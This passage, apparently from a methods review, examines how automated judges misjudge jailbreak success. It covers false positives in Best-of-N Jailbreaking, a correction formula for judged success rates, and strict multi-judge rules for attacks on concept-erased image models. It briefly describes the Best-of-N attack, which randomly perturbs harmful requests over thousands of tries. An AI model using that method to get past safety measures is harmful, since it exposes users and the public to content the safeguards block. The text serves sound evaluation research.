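*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) shows how much an automatic judge's error rate can vary. The attack makes random changes to a harmful request, such as scrambling letters, until a judge based on GPT-4o flags a reply as harmful or the attack reaches its limit (10,000 tries for text). People then reviewed the flagged replies. The reported false-positive rate for text was 1% on GPT-4o and 2% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 43% on the version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers. For image inputs, it was 22% on Gemini Flash.

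Some of the wrongly flagged replies asked the user for more details, described the input, or tried to unscramble it as a puzzle. Others were too short to help anyone, or purely fictional. Hughes and colleagues also tried to keep such replies from ending the search early, for instance by requiring a reply to have more than 50 words.

They don't say what the false-positive rates are shares of, but on any obvious reading, false positives change the circuit-breaker result a lot. Human review put the attack's success rate at 52% of requests. If the 43% is a share of the requests where the attack failed, the judge alone would have reported about 73%. If it is a share of the requests the judge flagged as successes, the figure would have been about 91%, and if it is a share of all requests, 95%.

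These measurements are old, and the models are no longer current. Wu and colleagues' 2026 human check of the HarmBench judge gave nearly the same overall success rate as the judge. That is encouraging, but mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out in the total.

False positives are especially harmful in long searches because an attack needs only one flagged reply to count as a success. A judge that seems almost perfect on single replies can therefore be unreliable over a whole search. If it wrongly flags one failed reply in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, a search of 1,000 failed replies has a 63% chance of ending in a false success.

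If the tester knows the judge's error rates, a simple formula corrects the total. Let $\pi$ be the true success rate, $s$ the judge's sensitivity (the share of true successes it flags) and $f$ its false-positive rate (the share of true failures it flags). The judged success rate is

$$p = s\pi + f(1-\pi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose the judge reports 30% successes, with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The true rate is then $(0.30-0.10)/(0.95-0.10)$, or about 23.5%. Out of 1,000 cases, about 235 succeeded, and the judge flagged 224 of them. It also flagged 76 of the 765 failures. A quarter of the flagged cases are therefore wrong, even though the false-positive rate is only 10%. This is why the denominator of Hughes and colleagues' rates matters.

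The correction depends heavily on the false-positive rate $f$. The true success rate would be 27.8% if $f$ were 5%, and 18.8% if $f$ were 15%. Reviewing 100 failures isn't enough to tell these two values of $f$ apart with confidence. Lowering the sensitivity from 95% to 85% matters less here, raising the corrected success rate only to 26.7%.

The tester also has to measure the judge's error rates on the same model and attack, and for the same unit that the success rate counts. Suppose two models both have a judged success rate of 30%, and the judge's sensitivity is 95% on both. If its false-positive rate is 2% on one model and 20% on the other, the true success rates are about 30% and 13%. The unit matters because if a case counts as a success when any of ten pictures is flagged, a false-positive rate of 2% per picture becomes about 18% per case, assuming independent mistakes.

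If people review random samples of both flagged and unflagged cases, there is no need to estimate $s$ and $f$ separately. In the example, reviewers would find that about 74.5% of the flagged cases and 1.7% of the unflagged ones were real successes. Weighting these by the size of each group gives $0.30 \times 0.745 + 0.70 \times 0.017$, or 23.5% again. This corrects the total but doesn't show which unreviewed verdicts are wrong.

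### Requiring several judges to agree

Komaei Koma and colleagues also report success under a stricter rule. A picture passes only if a detector finds the concept, ImageReward shows a sufficient match with the original prompt, and an aesthetic score is high enough. They argue that this makes it harder to exploit a flaw in any one score. For example, the rule would reject a beautiful picture without the requested fly, or a distorted one that happens to set off the detector.

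It also rejects many pictures that do show the concept. All figures in this table are percentages of prompts, and the attack is their own.

| Model | Concept only, no attack | All three, no attack | Concept only, attacked | All three, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 50 | 17 | not given | not given |
| UCE | 6 | 0 | 99 | 28 |
| ESD | 46 | 17 | 95 | 69 |
| MACE | 12 | 2 | 97 | 42 |
| SPM | 46 | 15 | 99 | 72 |
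| Receler | 26 | 9 | 99 | 55 |

Even the untouched model falls from 50% to 17%. Among the attacked models, UCE is as easy to break as any when judged by concept alone, but it looks the most secure under the stricter rule. Komaei Koma and colleagues explain that this is mostly because UCE's pictures are poor. An erasure method can therefore get a better safety result by making all of the model's pictures worse, even though a badly drawn nude would still bother someone who didn't want to see nudity.

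Requiring a match with the original prompt causes a similar problem. If the prompt describes a naked person on a beach and the erased model draws one in a bedroom, the match may fall below the cut-off even though the model can clearly still draw nudity. The rule could also reject deliberately rough or abstract pictures whose style lowers the aesthetic score.

Requiring all judges to agree reduces false positives but misses more true successes. If three judges each accept 90% of true successes and 10% of failures, and their mistakes are independent, all three will accept about 73% of the successes and 0.1% of the failures. Real judges' mistakes are probably correlated, so both effects are likely to be weaker.

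Two of the three judges here, ImageReward and the aesthetic score, aren't independent of the search either, because both guided it. Komaei Koma and colleagues say that these two scores shouldn't count as a separate evaluation. Their role in the search may help explain why the attacked SPM model passes the strict rule for 72% of prompts, while the untouched model passes for only 17%. The attack also had up to 100 tries per prompt, compared with one picture from the untouched model.

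The strict rule makes sense for measuring how often an attacker gets a convincing picture of a requested scene. If the tester wants to know whether a concept is still in the model, reliably detecting it should be enough, whatever the picture's quality. Reporting the three results separately, for both the untouched and the erased model, lets readers apply either standard.
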